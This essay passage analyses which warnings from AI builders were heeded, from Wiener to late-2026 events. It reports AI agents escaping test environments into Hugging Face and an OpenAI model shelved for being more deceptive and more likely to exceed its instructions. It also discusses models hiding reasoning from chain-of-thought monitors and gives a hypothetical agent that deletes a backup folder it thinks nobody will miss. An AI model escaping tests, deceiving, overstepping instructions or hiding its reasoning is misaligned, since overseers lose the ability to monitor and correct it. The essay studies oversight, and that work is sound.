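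The three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies on 8 October. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, sets out what each of them said about the reasons:

- Korbak said OpenAI's head of safety told him, though not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said OpenAI accused her of reading an executive's email. The company had given her access to the account for recruiting, and she said she had asked its IT staff to remove the access when she no longer needed it. They had not done so. According to the letter, she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.
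- Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations. He had been trying to get several companies to promise to keep their models' reasoning readable, and he said that board members and senior executives knew about this work.

In the letter, Korbak and colleagues denied leaking the material for an article in *The Information*, a technology news site, about OpenAI's Astra model being harder to monitor. They said the leak had damaged their own work on the subject. They also mentioned a rumour about a board memo that somebody had shared, which OpenAI had never raised with them. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside auditors inside the company, to avoid changes that would make its models harder to monitor, and to tell staff clearly how they may work with outsiders.

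The researchers acknowledge that they dealt extensively with outside organisations and that Wang opened a sensitive email, but they disagree with OpenAI about whether they had permission. According to the letter, OpenAI was writing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation while the investigation was under way. Korbak could therefore have broken a new rule in good faith, or OpenAI could have applied one to conduct that it had previously accepted.

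Their public criticism alone is a weak explanation, because all three had posted about AI safety for weeks without losing their jobs. But OpenAI's denial doesn't settle the matter either, because a company can object to employees' contact with an evaluator and describe the objection as one about confidentiality. Koch fairly points out that an outside auditor is of little use if employees are afraid to talk to it.

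OpenAI has not said which information the three mishandled, who received it or what harm it did. Reports differ on whether METR was involved in the dismissals. The Straits Times reported on 2 October that the alleged violations included work with an outside evaluator, but a week later Forlini wrote that OpenAI had not linked the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. Employers often have legal reasons to say little about individual staff, so OpenAI's silence doesn't prove that it has something to hide. There also isn't enough evidence to say that it punished the three for a warning. Their colleagues may still believe that it did, and according to the letter, some were already afraid to speak. California's whistleblower law might not reassure them, since it does not clearly cover reports to an outside evaluator such as METR.

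### Regulators and Congress

The US Federal Trade Commission had begun a broad investigation of safety practices at Anthropic and OpenAI by the end of September, according to a Washington Post report cited by The Straits Times. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission also planned to open formal investigations of both companies, perhaps that month. Under the AI Act, European officials can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption applies to models that are being tested. If they are right, the Act might not cover the incidents that prompted the investigations.

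Members of Congress put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, which the news site Transformer compared in December in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much else they would require:

| Proposal | Main difference |
| --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
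| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for unintended harm to others, and lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow |

Requiring approval before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test. Evaluators inside OpenAI would have been more likely to hear about the two employees' emails, as long as staff felt free to talk to them.

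The SAFE AI Act came closest to what the lab employees had requested, and went further by letting the government order a slowdown as well as prepare for one. But it would not bind Chinese labs, which is why the employees had asked for an international effort. The draft had one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. In early December, none of the three proposals was law.

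## What separates the warnings that were acted on from the rest

Since 1947, the people in charge have clearly done what AI's builders asked in two cases. Google gave up Project Maven in 2018, and in 2024 OpenAI dropped the exit terms that threatened former employees' shares. Google and OpenAI each have two rows in the table below because each also received a warning it did not act on. The column on outside bodies lists only those that took up the question or already controlled the money, since a legislature could in principle order almost anything.

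| Case | Framing | What the speakers wanted | Who would have paid | Alone or together | Incident | Outside body that could compel action | Reception |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Norbert Wiener, 1947–64 | Loss of control, jobs, military use | Understanding that keeps pace with machines; no help with weapons | Computer makers, employers, armed forces | Alone | No | None | Disputed |
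| Joseph Weizenbaum, 1976 | Tasks unfit for computers | Researchers who refuse some projects | Researchers, some patients | Alone in public | Decades later | None until Illinois in 2025 | Disputed, then absorbed |
| Expert systems, 1976–87 | Overselling | Honest names and promises | Companies, laboratories | A few colleagues | Market collapse | DARPA, as a funder | Ignored, though many agreed |
| Missile defence and military AI, 1983–88 | Military use | No reliance on untestable software | Contractors, laboratories, the president | Together, plus one resignation | No | Congress | Disputed, partly absorbed |
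| Loss of control, 1951–2016 | Loss of control | Safety research | Funders | Alone, later thousands | No | None | Absorbed |
| Google: Maven, 2018 | Military use | An end to one contract and a ban on such work | Google | Thousands | No | None | Acted on, partly reversed in 2025 |
| Google: language models, 2020–21 | Harm to particular groups | Smaller, documented models | Google | A small team | Later, with chatbots | None | Absorbed; Google forced out two researchers |
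| Statements of 2023 | Loss of control | A six-month pause | A few labs | Thousands | In 2026 | Governments | Absorbed |
| OpenAI: exit terms, 2024 | Secrecy about risk | Freedom to criticise | OpenAI | A few, with press help | No | None at the time | Acted on |
| OpenAI: computing power, 2024 | Loss of control | More resources for safety | OpenAI | A few | In 2026 | None | Disputed |
| Lab employees, 2026 | Loss of control | Tools for pacing | Governments, later the labs | More than a thousand | Just before | US government | Absorbed so far |

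### Cost and the main business

How much people had to give up explains only some of their responses to warnings. OpenAI gave up little by changing its exit terms, since the company said it had never used the clause about shares. But researchers kept giving parts of their programs hopeful names after Drew McDermott asked them to stop in 1976, even though plainer names would have taken almost no effort. And in 2018 Google withdrew from bidding for a $10 billion cloud contract as well as from Maven, despite the money at stake.

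Cost matters in other fields. In 2001 the European Environment Agency published 14 histories of health and environmental hazards, in most of which officials had ignored early warnings. The agency's *Science for precautionary decision-making* repeats that study's conclusion that a lack of political will seemed to matter even more than a lack of trusted information when costs and benefits conflicted.

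How much of an organisation's purpose a warning calls into question may be a better guide than money to whether it is acted on. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 people, mostly software engineers, about ethical concerns they had at work, and interviewed 21 of them. One engineer found an error in a simulation of construction cranes. Several cranes had recently had serious accidents, so the company welcomed the report and traced the error to a data-entry mistake. Another objected to a feature that would have rounded off property locations and denied some people insurance. A third had to build a model to find customers likely to take on debts they could not sustain, and no change to the code would have met his objection.

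Widder and colleagues found that concerns about an organisation's established goals were harder to resolve than concerns about bugs. One engineer at a payday lender thought it was pointless to say anything, because his objection was to payday lending itself. He imagined telling the founders he would leave unless they shut the company down, and hearing them answer, "Alright, leave, I guess." The study's respondents volunteered because they had a concern, so it can't show how common these situations are.

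This pattern fits most of the table. The exit terms were not part of what OpenAI sold, and Maven was a special job for one customer. Building smaller language models, pausing training and setting aside a fifth of OpenAI's chips would all have affected the main product. A missile shield was the whole purpose of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). McDermott's warning about hopeful names remains an exception, since plainer names would not have threatened anyone's business.

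### Research and documents

People are more likely to respond to a warning if they can do so with research or paperwork, and that is usually the form their response takes. Weizenbaum's readers took the term "ELIZA effect" from his warning, David Parnas's critics received funding for work on battle management, and governments set up safety institutes after the public warnings of 2023. Google responded to the Maven letter with a set of principles, though it also gave up the contract.

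The same pattern appears in *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020), a survey of campaigns by AI researchers and technology workers from 2013 to 2019. Belfield lists eight research groups and other organisations, including OpenAI, that the community set up between December 2014 and November 2017 to study or shape AI's effects on society. After several thousand researchers signed the Asilomar AI Principles in 2017, other bodies published more than a dozen further sets of principles. Belfield reasonably counts all this as achievement, but none of it required anyone to stop building anything.

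Companies have a reason to prefer this kind of answer. *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 2024) points out that by hiring its own ethicists, a company keeps control over how they apply their expertise to its products. If managers reject an ethicist's diagnosis, the ethicist has to protest like any other employee. Timnit Gebru was in this position at Google in 2020.

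### Claims that someone can check

Both successful warnings concerned facts a journalist could confirm. Google had a contract with the Pentagon, and OpenAI's exit papers contained a clause about shares. Nobody could confirm in the same way whether Wiener was right about learning machines, or whether OpenAI spent enough on safety.

Good evidence also affects whether people speak up at all. *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions* (Miceli and Near, 1985) drew on questionnaires from nearly 8,600 randomly selected employees of 15 organisations. Employees who believed they had seen wrongdoing were more likely to report it if it was serious and they had convincing evidence. The sample is large and unusually well chosen, but the study measures who reports wrongdoing, not whether anyone stops it. Its findings suggest that an employee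 with only a forecast is less likely to come forward than one with a document.

Parnas's warning is the clearest counterexample to this explanation. The panel he had left conceded much of what he said about missile defence software but disagreed with his conclusion, and the programme kept growing. When a warning's claims can be checked, people lose one reason for refusing to act on it, but they can still say that the danger is acceptable.

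### Bargaining power

Belfield attributed the successes up to 2019 mainly to a shared culture and a shortage of people with the right skills. Estimates of the number of AI specialists ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000, and someone with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. In a small British survey, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. Google also depended on the goodwill of consumers, which made it more vulnerable to bad publicity than a company such as Palantir, whose customers are mostly large organisations.

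Belfield also applied the idea of a "veto player", someone whose agreement a group needs before it can change anything. The idea fits Maven well, because Google needed its engineers to do the new work and they could block it by refusing. In another protest that year, nine Google engineers refused to build a security feature that would have helped the company win sensitive military contracts. But a veto is much less useful to people who, like the signatories of 2023, want to stop what a company already does every day.

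A threat can work outside companies too. In April 2018, 50 researchers threatened to boycott the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) because they suspected it of developing autonomous weapons with an arms company. KAIST soon said it would not work on such weapons. It may never have intended to, in which case it gave up nothing by saying so.

*No Simple Fix* (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 2024) examined 71 incidents from 2008 to 2023 in which AI directly harmed workers. In one, an algorithm at Stanford's hospital gave medical residents only 7 of 5,000 COVID-19 vaccine doses, although many residents worked closely with infected patients. The residents protested in an open letter. Employers fixed the problem in six of the seven incidents in which workers with scarce skills took action against an algorithm that managed them.

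Those six are hard to compare with the average. The paper reports that employers fixed 26% of all incidents, but it gives rates of 43% to 54% for the three main types of harm, which cannot average 26%. Its detailed results are consistent with about 33 fixed incidents, or 46%. Six out of seven is well above either figure, though seven is a small sample. The incidents also come from press reports, and the public seldom hears about an internal complaint unless the company has resolved it and is happy to say so.

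Several of the builders had bargaining power but did not use it to press for the remedies that the warnings called for. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit in 2023 to bring back Sam Altman, but nobody organised a similar threat over the safety team's access to chips. The people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026 petitioned the government instead of refusing to work, although they included the chief scientists of three frontier labs, whose skills were extremely scarce.

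Protesters are also often a small minority of employees. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan found 25 collective actions over AI in the American technology industry between 2010 and 2020, ten of them against particular contracts. In one, 290 of Microsoft's more than 130,000 employees asked the company to cancel a $479 million contract with the US Army. In 2020 other employees asked Microsoft to end its contract with the Seattle police. Managers ignored the request, but the following month the company restricted the use of its facial recognition software. The archive records what workers did more fully than what they achieved, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate.

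### Incidents

Google gave up Maven and OpenAI changed its exit terms after the press revealed something embarrassing, though there had been no accident in either case. Publicity may have some of the same effect as an accident, because managers can no longer hope that the problem will stay inside the company.

The best evidence that an incident changes minds is OpenAI's decision to move engineers to security work after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Yet the lab employees asked for pacing in the same month that news of the break-in came out, and they have not received it. An incident seems to build the most support for the remedy that would have prevented it. Companies could respond to the break-ins by monitoring tests more closely, without slowing the automation of AI research.

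Even visible victims may not prompt action. The European Environment Agency recounts how, in 1956, Japanese officials identified a severe disease among people who ate fish from Minamata Bay and traced it to waste from a chemical factory. The government neither stopped the pollution nor banned people from eating the fish. Chisso, the factory's owner, kept using the process that released mercury until 1968. In the United States, experts warned in 1925 that adding lead to petrol would harm people's health, but the country didn't begin phasing it out until the 1970s. The agency chose most of its histories because warnings had failed, so they can't show how often an incident leads to action.

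### Outside authority

Neither success required outside authority, and such authority wasn't sufficient elsewhere. Congress had the power to stop missile defence but kept paying for it, and governments, which had the power to order a pause in 2023, held a summit instead. In late 2013 the countries in the UN's forum on conventional weapons agreed to discuss autonomous weapons, and 4,500 AI and robotics researchers eventually signed a 2015 letter of concern, but the talks had not produced a ban when Belfield wrote in 2020.

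Legal authority may matter more for people who have little power of their own. In the incidents Nedzhvetskaya and Tan studied, workers without recognised expertise who took legal action against algorithmic management won a fix in seven of nine cases. Some were gig workers, whom a platform could easily replace. Contractors who label data for AI researchers usually can't threaten to leave for a rival the way the researchers can.

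Authority may also determine whether a victory lasts. Google removed its pledge on weapons in 2025 by changing a web page. OpenAI cannot repeal SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, although Congress might override it. This is only one comparison, and the California law is just a year old, but a company can withdraw a voluntary commitment once the pressure has gone, whereas a legislature has to vote again to repeal a law.

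### Were the warnings wrong, vague or early?

Perhaps the people in charge had good reasons to set some warnings aside, though all six explanations so far assume they should have listened. Wiener's forecast of mass unemployment did not come true in the period he gave, and he did not say who should carry out the remedy he proposed in 1960. Weizenbaum's rule against projects with unforeseeable side effects would have prevented much useful research. I. J. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. If a government had restricted AI research in 1965 because of his argument, it would have given up decades of useful software to prevent a danger that no computer of the time could pose.

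The pause letter of 2023 is open to the same objection. Companies later trained models far more capable than GPT-4, and the catastrophe the letter's signatories feared has not happened. They could answer that they wanted time to prepare for later systems, and that such systems broke out of their test environments in 2026. Still, an official in 2023 could reasonably doubt that a six-month pause would make much difference.

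Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, confirmed only four of 88 alleged false alarms. Their test was demanding because later science had to show with high confidence that the danger a government had regulated did not exist. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks. In another third the evidence was still uncertain, so those cases did not count as false alarms.

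Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the researchers had labelled many uncertain risks as real, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements and statistical links as proof of cause. Cox argued that such criteria could classify even a non-existent risk as real, which might explain why the researchers found so few false alarms. He was replying to an earlier version of the study, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), but the later chapter uses the same definition and 88 cases. The four false alarms are therefore better read as a minimum. The test would also be nearly useless for loss of control, because nobody can show with high confidence that an unbuilt machine would be harmless.

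The rival explanation, that warnings succeeded or failed on merit, explains a good part of the table, especially the older rows. It doesn't explain why warnings that were specific, timely and right still failed. Drew McDermott described the collapse of the expert-systems market about three years before it began, to an audience that mostly agreed with him. Two OpenAI employees emailed executives about poor monitoring of tests only months before the company's agents escaped from a test.

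A warning's merit is also hard to separate from the cost of acting on it, because people look harder for faults in a warning when they would have to pay for the fix. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* describes two sources of resistance to precaution: groups that expect short-term costs, and scientists who wait for very strong evidence before they accept that something causes harm. An executive who demands proof may be resisting for either reason, and outsiders usually can't tell which.

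### GPT-2, a warning its makers acted on

OpenAI arguably acted on an exaggerated warning in 2019, which suggests that merit doesn't decide which warnings people act on. That February it announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually coherent text, but released only a small version with 124 million parameters. It held back the larger versions because it feared people would misuse them, for instance to generate convincing fakes automatically.

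OpenAI then released the model in stages. A medium version followed in May, a 774-million-parameter version in August, and the full 1,558-million-parameter model in November. VentureBeat's *OpenAI releases curtailed version of GPT-2 language model* quotes OpenAI as saying that the delays would "allow time for risk analyses" and that it could use what it learned from smaller models to decide about larger ones. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the experiment, also describes research with outside partners. OpenAI said in its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* that malicious use of the August version could still change its plans for the full model.

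Many researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger of GPT-2. Several tried to copy the model, and some succeeded at least in part, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. One of them, Connor Leahy, announced that he would release his copy in defiance of OpenAI. When the full model came out, OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The company had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had not found them doing it. It added that it could not know about every threat.

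The lack of misuse could mean that the danger was small or that the delay worked. The copies make the second explanation less likely, since a determined criminal as skilled as the people who made them did not have to wait for OpenAI. The warning was probably too strong for GPT-2 and about right for the much better models that followed. The delay also had some value because people could learn to manage a staged release with a fairly harmless model, before a mistake would matter much.

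OpenAI could easily act on this warning because it had issued the warning itself and needed nobody else's agreement. It also wasn't selling GPT-2, so it gave up little by waiting nine months. No accident, protest or regulator prompted the delay. This small sacrifice explains the decision better than the strength of the evidence does. The staged release was also a research project, which gave OpenAI's researchers something to publish.

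### Three rules that could fail

Eleven rows with two successes cannot establish any of these explanations. If an irrelevant feature appears at random in four of the eleven, the chance that both successes have it is 6 in 55, or about 11%. If someone tests six such features, unrelated to each other, the chance that at least one fits both successes is about 50%. Anyone who fills in such a table also knows how each case ended, and may choose words like "checkable" or "main business" to fit the outcomes.

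The cases are also unusual because most people in the builders' position say nothing, and only a few of those who speak are remembered. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a survey of 421 software developers, over half of whom had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Most said they would turn a blind eye if their work put them in a compromising position.

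The patterns are more useful as predictions that later cases can disprove. These three use thresholds chosen to fit the past, so their success with old cases counts for little:

1. **Main products.** If builders ask a company to hold back its main product for three months or more, it will refuse unless a law compels it or its main rivals accept the same limit. A single company that agrees on its own would break the rule. GPT-2 doesn't break it, because OpenAI was not selling the model.
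2. **Research before limits.** If a warning asks for a limit on AI as well as for research, testing or documents, the people who receive it will begin some of the research, testing or documents within a year, and will not adopt the limit within two. The rule fails if they adopt the limit in that time, or if they do nothing at all in the first year.
3. **Small contracts.** If at least 5% of a company's staff publicly oppose a contract worth less than 1% of its annual revenue, the company will cancel it or announce that it won't renew it within six months. Maven is the only case in the table that met both conditions, so this is the rule most likely to fail.

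## Do these patterns predict which concerns of 2026 are heeded?

Four concerns of late 2026 can test the patterns: weak cryptography, AI reasoning that people can no longer read, chatbots that befriend children, and the speed of AI research. The three numbered rules are too narrow on their own, since none covers the cryptography warning, but the wider pattern behind them applies. People tend to act on a warning if somebody can check its claims and its remedy doesn't disrupt their main business. Otherwise they tend to take up only the research and paperwork.

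### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In the joint statement, Anthropic (2026) said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed.

Much of this cryptography depends on problems that are easy to set and hard to solve. In RSA, a widely used method, the problem is to undo a multiplication. A computer can multiply the prime numbers 53 and 61 instantly to get 3,233, but it has to search to recover them from 3,233. With numbers hundreds of digits long, the search would take longer than any attacker could wait. A mathematical weakness is a shortcut through such a search. The companies did not say which methods they had found shortcuts for, and they are keeping the details secret.

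A replacement already existed in post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematical problems that even a quantum computer should not be able to solve quickly. NIST, the American standards agency, had published standards for it. The companies said their findings did not affect these standards and asked everyone to switch sooner. Banks, hospitals and governments would have to pay for new software and equipment, but switching would not require any company to sell less AI.

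The public could not check the discovery because it was secret, but the people who had to act on it could. The companies told the American government first, and British officials later confirmed that the discovery was real. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, said that he had been briefed and that it was "a big deal" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The patterns therefore predict that this warning will lead to action.

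The government and companies acted before the public announcement. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the switch to post-quantum cryptography. Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the government's advice the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI, whose own switch had been several years away, moved it up to the first half of 2027.

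It is harder to say how much of this the warning caused. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that an executive order earlier in the year had already moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, and that Google was aiming for 2029. Officials were already worried about quantum computers. Willison (2026) quotes a comment from July that this "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis" (code-breaking), because the move to new methods was already under way. The labs were urging people to do what they had already decided to do, which is much easier than persuading them to stop.

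In the same week, Anthropic published research that weakens the mathematical basis of two of the new standards. According to Otto, Anthropic said the method did not break the standards in practice but left the company "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. The joint statement described the two sets of findings as unrelated. Organisations that switch to the new standards now may have to switch again, so the NSA also stressed equipment whose cryptography is easy to replace.

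The companies did not propose to slow their own research. They argued that slowing down would not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries, although both companies had endorsed the call for pacing in July. They restricted access to the findings and added safeguards to keep their models from helping with new attacks. These measures limit AI, but they cover a use that few paying customers want.

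### Reasoning that people can read

The second warning concerns the notes that language models write as they work through long problems, which researchers call a chain of thought. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that a model can do only so much thinking before it has to write something down, so it makes notes, reads them back and continues. By a convenient accident, people or another AI model can read these notes for signs of trouble.

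Suppose a company asks an AI agent to free up space on its computers. The agent writes in its notes that the backup folder is the largest and that nobody will notice if it disappears, then issues a command to delete it. A monitor that reads the notes can stop the agent in time. If the agent reasons the same way without writing notes, the monitor sees only a command to delete a folder, which looks like many other commands.

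In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues called chain-of-thought monitoring an opportunity that might be fragile. The group included Yoshua Bengio and people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. They asked for more research and investment in monitoring, and recommended that developers consider how their decisions would affect monitorability. Britain's AI Security Institute defines monitorability, in its *Technical primer* (2026), as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. According to Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, the group also wanted developers to measure monitorability and report it.

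A lab can measure and report monitorability without changing a product. Some researchers also want a firm limit that would bar labs from ever trading readable reasoning for better performance. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) also argues that capability must not come at the expense of people's ability to examine a system. The proposed limit would affect every lab's main product, since a model that needs to write out less of its reasoning can be cheaper and more capable. The second rule therefore predicts that labs will study the problem within a year but will not adopt the limit within two.

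The labs have so far acted as predicted. OpenAI's researchers published ways to measure monitorability in December 2025. In September 2026 the news site The Information reported that the design of OpenAI's Astra model let it do more of its thinking without writing it out. Hashim quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt as saying that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

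Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and an author of the 2025 paper, replied that the company cared deeply about monitoring. He said that Astra's depth, or how much thinking it can do before it must write a note, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. For example, if GPT-4 could take 100 steps between notes, Astra could take at most 200. On a problem of 10,000 steps, Astra would have to write at least 50 notes, compared with at least 100 for GPT-4.

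This is a good answer to the fear that Astra no longer needs notes at all. It's less reassuring about the trend, because a model can become harder to monitor even if its depth stays the same. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), researchers including Pachocki found that models that predict text better also reason better without notes. Their measures were imperfect, but they concluded that models would become harder to monitor in this way as companies scaled them up.

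Britain's AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion from its own tests of new models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported in December that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". The institute cannot make a lab change its design, and it said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was not seeking to impose requirements. The European Union has gone a little further. Under its code of practice, the requested reports become filings to the EU's AI Office, according to Constantin.

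So far, this fits the pattern of absorption. OpenAI has published candid research on a problem that it expects its own models to make worse. Tomek Korbak, the first author of the 2025 paper, worked on that research, but OpenAI dismissed him before publishing it, and he and the company dispute the reasons. The rule's two-year period ends in July 2027, so a lab could still prove the prediction wrong.

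### Chatbots, companions and children

Joseph Weizenbaum worried about adults who confided in a program that only rearranged their words. Parents and clinicians now worry about children confiding in chatbots that can keep up a friendship for months. They fear the chatbots will isolate children, expose them to sexual material or encourage them to harm themselves. Some want warnings and parental controls, and others want companies to keep children off these products. With these measures, companies would lose users or some of their users' time.

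The harm here is visible. Parents have sued Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, and OpenAI after their children killed themselves.

OpenAI's vice president in charge of product policy opposed a planned "adult mode" that would have let ChatGPT write erotica for adults. She doubted that the company could keep teenagers away from it. OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026. The company said that she had discriminated against a male colleague and that her departure was unrelated to any concern she had raised. She said the accusation was false. Nobody outside the company has enough evidence to decide between them, so her dismissal can't be counted as punishment for a warning. In March OpenAI put adult mode on hold indefinitely, but her objection was only one of several possible reasons.

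For chatbots and children, the patterns predict notices and safety procedures without limits on the product. California's decisions in October 2025 fit that prediction almost exactly. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, which requires companies to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. It must also take steps to keep sexual images away from them. On the same day, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill that would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging suicide. He said the bill might amount to a complete ban for minors. New York already had a law requiring reminders and a procedure for suicidal users.

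Other decisions contradict the prediction. Illinois banned companies from offering AI therapy in August 2025, which is a limit rather than a notice. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped offering users under 18 its main product, open-ended conversations with its characters. No law required the change and its larger rivals had not agreed to do the same, though the company was facing lawsuits and angry senators.

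Character.AI gave up part of its main product, which counts against the first rule's assumption that companies protect theirs. It does not strictly break the rule, because the rule covers only requests from builders and this demand came from parents and politicians. The company probably gave way because lawsuits had made it expensive to go on as before. In the patterns, incidents and outside authority were weak influences, but here the two together seem to have been strong.

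### Pacing

In July 2026, lab employees asked for tools to slow AI development. Their request has nearly every feature that, under these patterns, makes a warning less likely to be heeded. It concerns the labs' main product, and it rests on a forecast about automated research that nobody can yet check. Governments would have to act together before anybody could use the tools. The patterns predict that the request will lead to statements, standards and research, but not to a slowdown.

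Despite many statements, no government has limited the speed of AI research or built the means to do so. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. Six days later, Dario Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", as reported in *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?* (Hendrix, 2026). The White House obtained a voluntary accord on safety controls. On 22 September the British prime minister promised to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely.

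OpenAI came closest to breaking the first rule when, in late September, it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

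OpenAI cancelled the model although no law forced it to and no rival had agreed to wait. But it went on selling the previous Astra, so it was withdrawing a faulty version, as a car maker might, rather than holding back its main product for three months. Jackson gave the company credit for this but objected that a private company should not make the decision. The objection is fair, because customers might like the next faulty model, which would give the company a reason to keep selling it.

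### Counting hits and misses

A simpler rule might predict as well as the patterns do. One such rule is that people heed only warnings about things that have already caused visible harm. In this table, "heeded" means that the people in charge adopted a substantial part of the remedy, including any limit it called for.

| Concern | Patterns predict | Visible-harm rule predicts | By 5 December 2026 |
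| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cryptography | Heeded | Not heeded | Heeded by officials and the two labs |
| Readable reasoning | Not heeded | Not heeded | Not heeded; absorbed |
| Chatbots and children | Not heeded | Heeded | Heeded in part |
| Pacing | Not heeded | Not heeded | Not heeded; absorbed |

The patterns and the visible-harm rule each predict the outcome correctly for three of the four concerns. The patterns are wrong about the limits on chatbots, and the visible-harm rule is wrong about cryptography, where officials acted although nobody had reported an attack. Coin tosses would get at least three right about 31% of the time.

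Even these scores depend on judgement. The break-ins of summer 2026 were visible. If they count as harm from AI that moves too fast, the simpler rule should have predicted success for pacing, and it gets only two right. If the veto of AB 1064 matters more than what Illinois and Character.AI did, the patterns get all four right.

A third rule, that people heed a warning when a remedy is ready to use, also fits all four cases. Post-quantum standards existed, and a company can close accounts that belong to children. Nobody has shown how to keep a much more capable model's reasoning readable, or how to verify an international slowdown. This rule is plausible, but it's easy to invent a rule that fits so few cases after looking at them.

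The patterns have the same fault, since they date from December 2026, when most of these outcomes were already known and the chatbot laws were more than a year old. The list of four concerns also includes only prominent ones, so it leaves out any warning that no newspaper covered. Read strictly, the numbered rules have not passed or failed on any of the four. The second rule comes closest because it makes a prediction about readable reasoning, but the deadline for that prediction has not arrived.

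### A fairer test

A fairer test would use future warnings. Researchers could decide now to include every public warning in 2027 and 2028 signed by at least five current or recent employees of a frontier lab, and every public resignation over safety in those years. The sample would then include obscure warnings as well as famous ones.

Within a week of each warning, two people would independently record whether the remedy affects a main product, whether an outsider can check the claim, whether harm is already visible and whether a remedy is ready. Each rule would then give a prediction, with a date and a description of what would count as success. A year or two later, judges who had not seen the predictions would decide what had happened.

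The test would need many warnings, because only those on which the two rules disagree can show which is better. The patterns and the visible-harm rule disagree about two of the four concerns here, and each is right about one. If they disagreed about 20 warnings and one rule was right about 15 of them, a result at least that favourable to that rule would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. Since the rules now disagree about half the concerns, finding 20 disagreements would take about 40 warnings.

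Four predictions can go on record straight away. The first and third are the more useful, because the two rules disagree about them.

| Event | Deadline | Patterns | Visible-harm rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic and OpenAI both finish switching to post-quantum cryptography, with no known attack that uses the weaknesses | 30 June 2027 | Yes | No |
| A frontier lab binds itself publicly never to trade readable reasoning for performance | 15 July 2027 | No | No |
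| OpenAI, Google or Meta stops under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its main chatbot | 31 December 2027 | No | Yes |
| The United States and at least one other country agree on a binding limit on the speed of automated AI research | 28 July 2028 | No | No |
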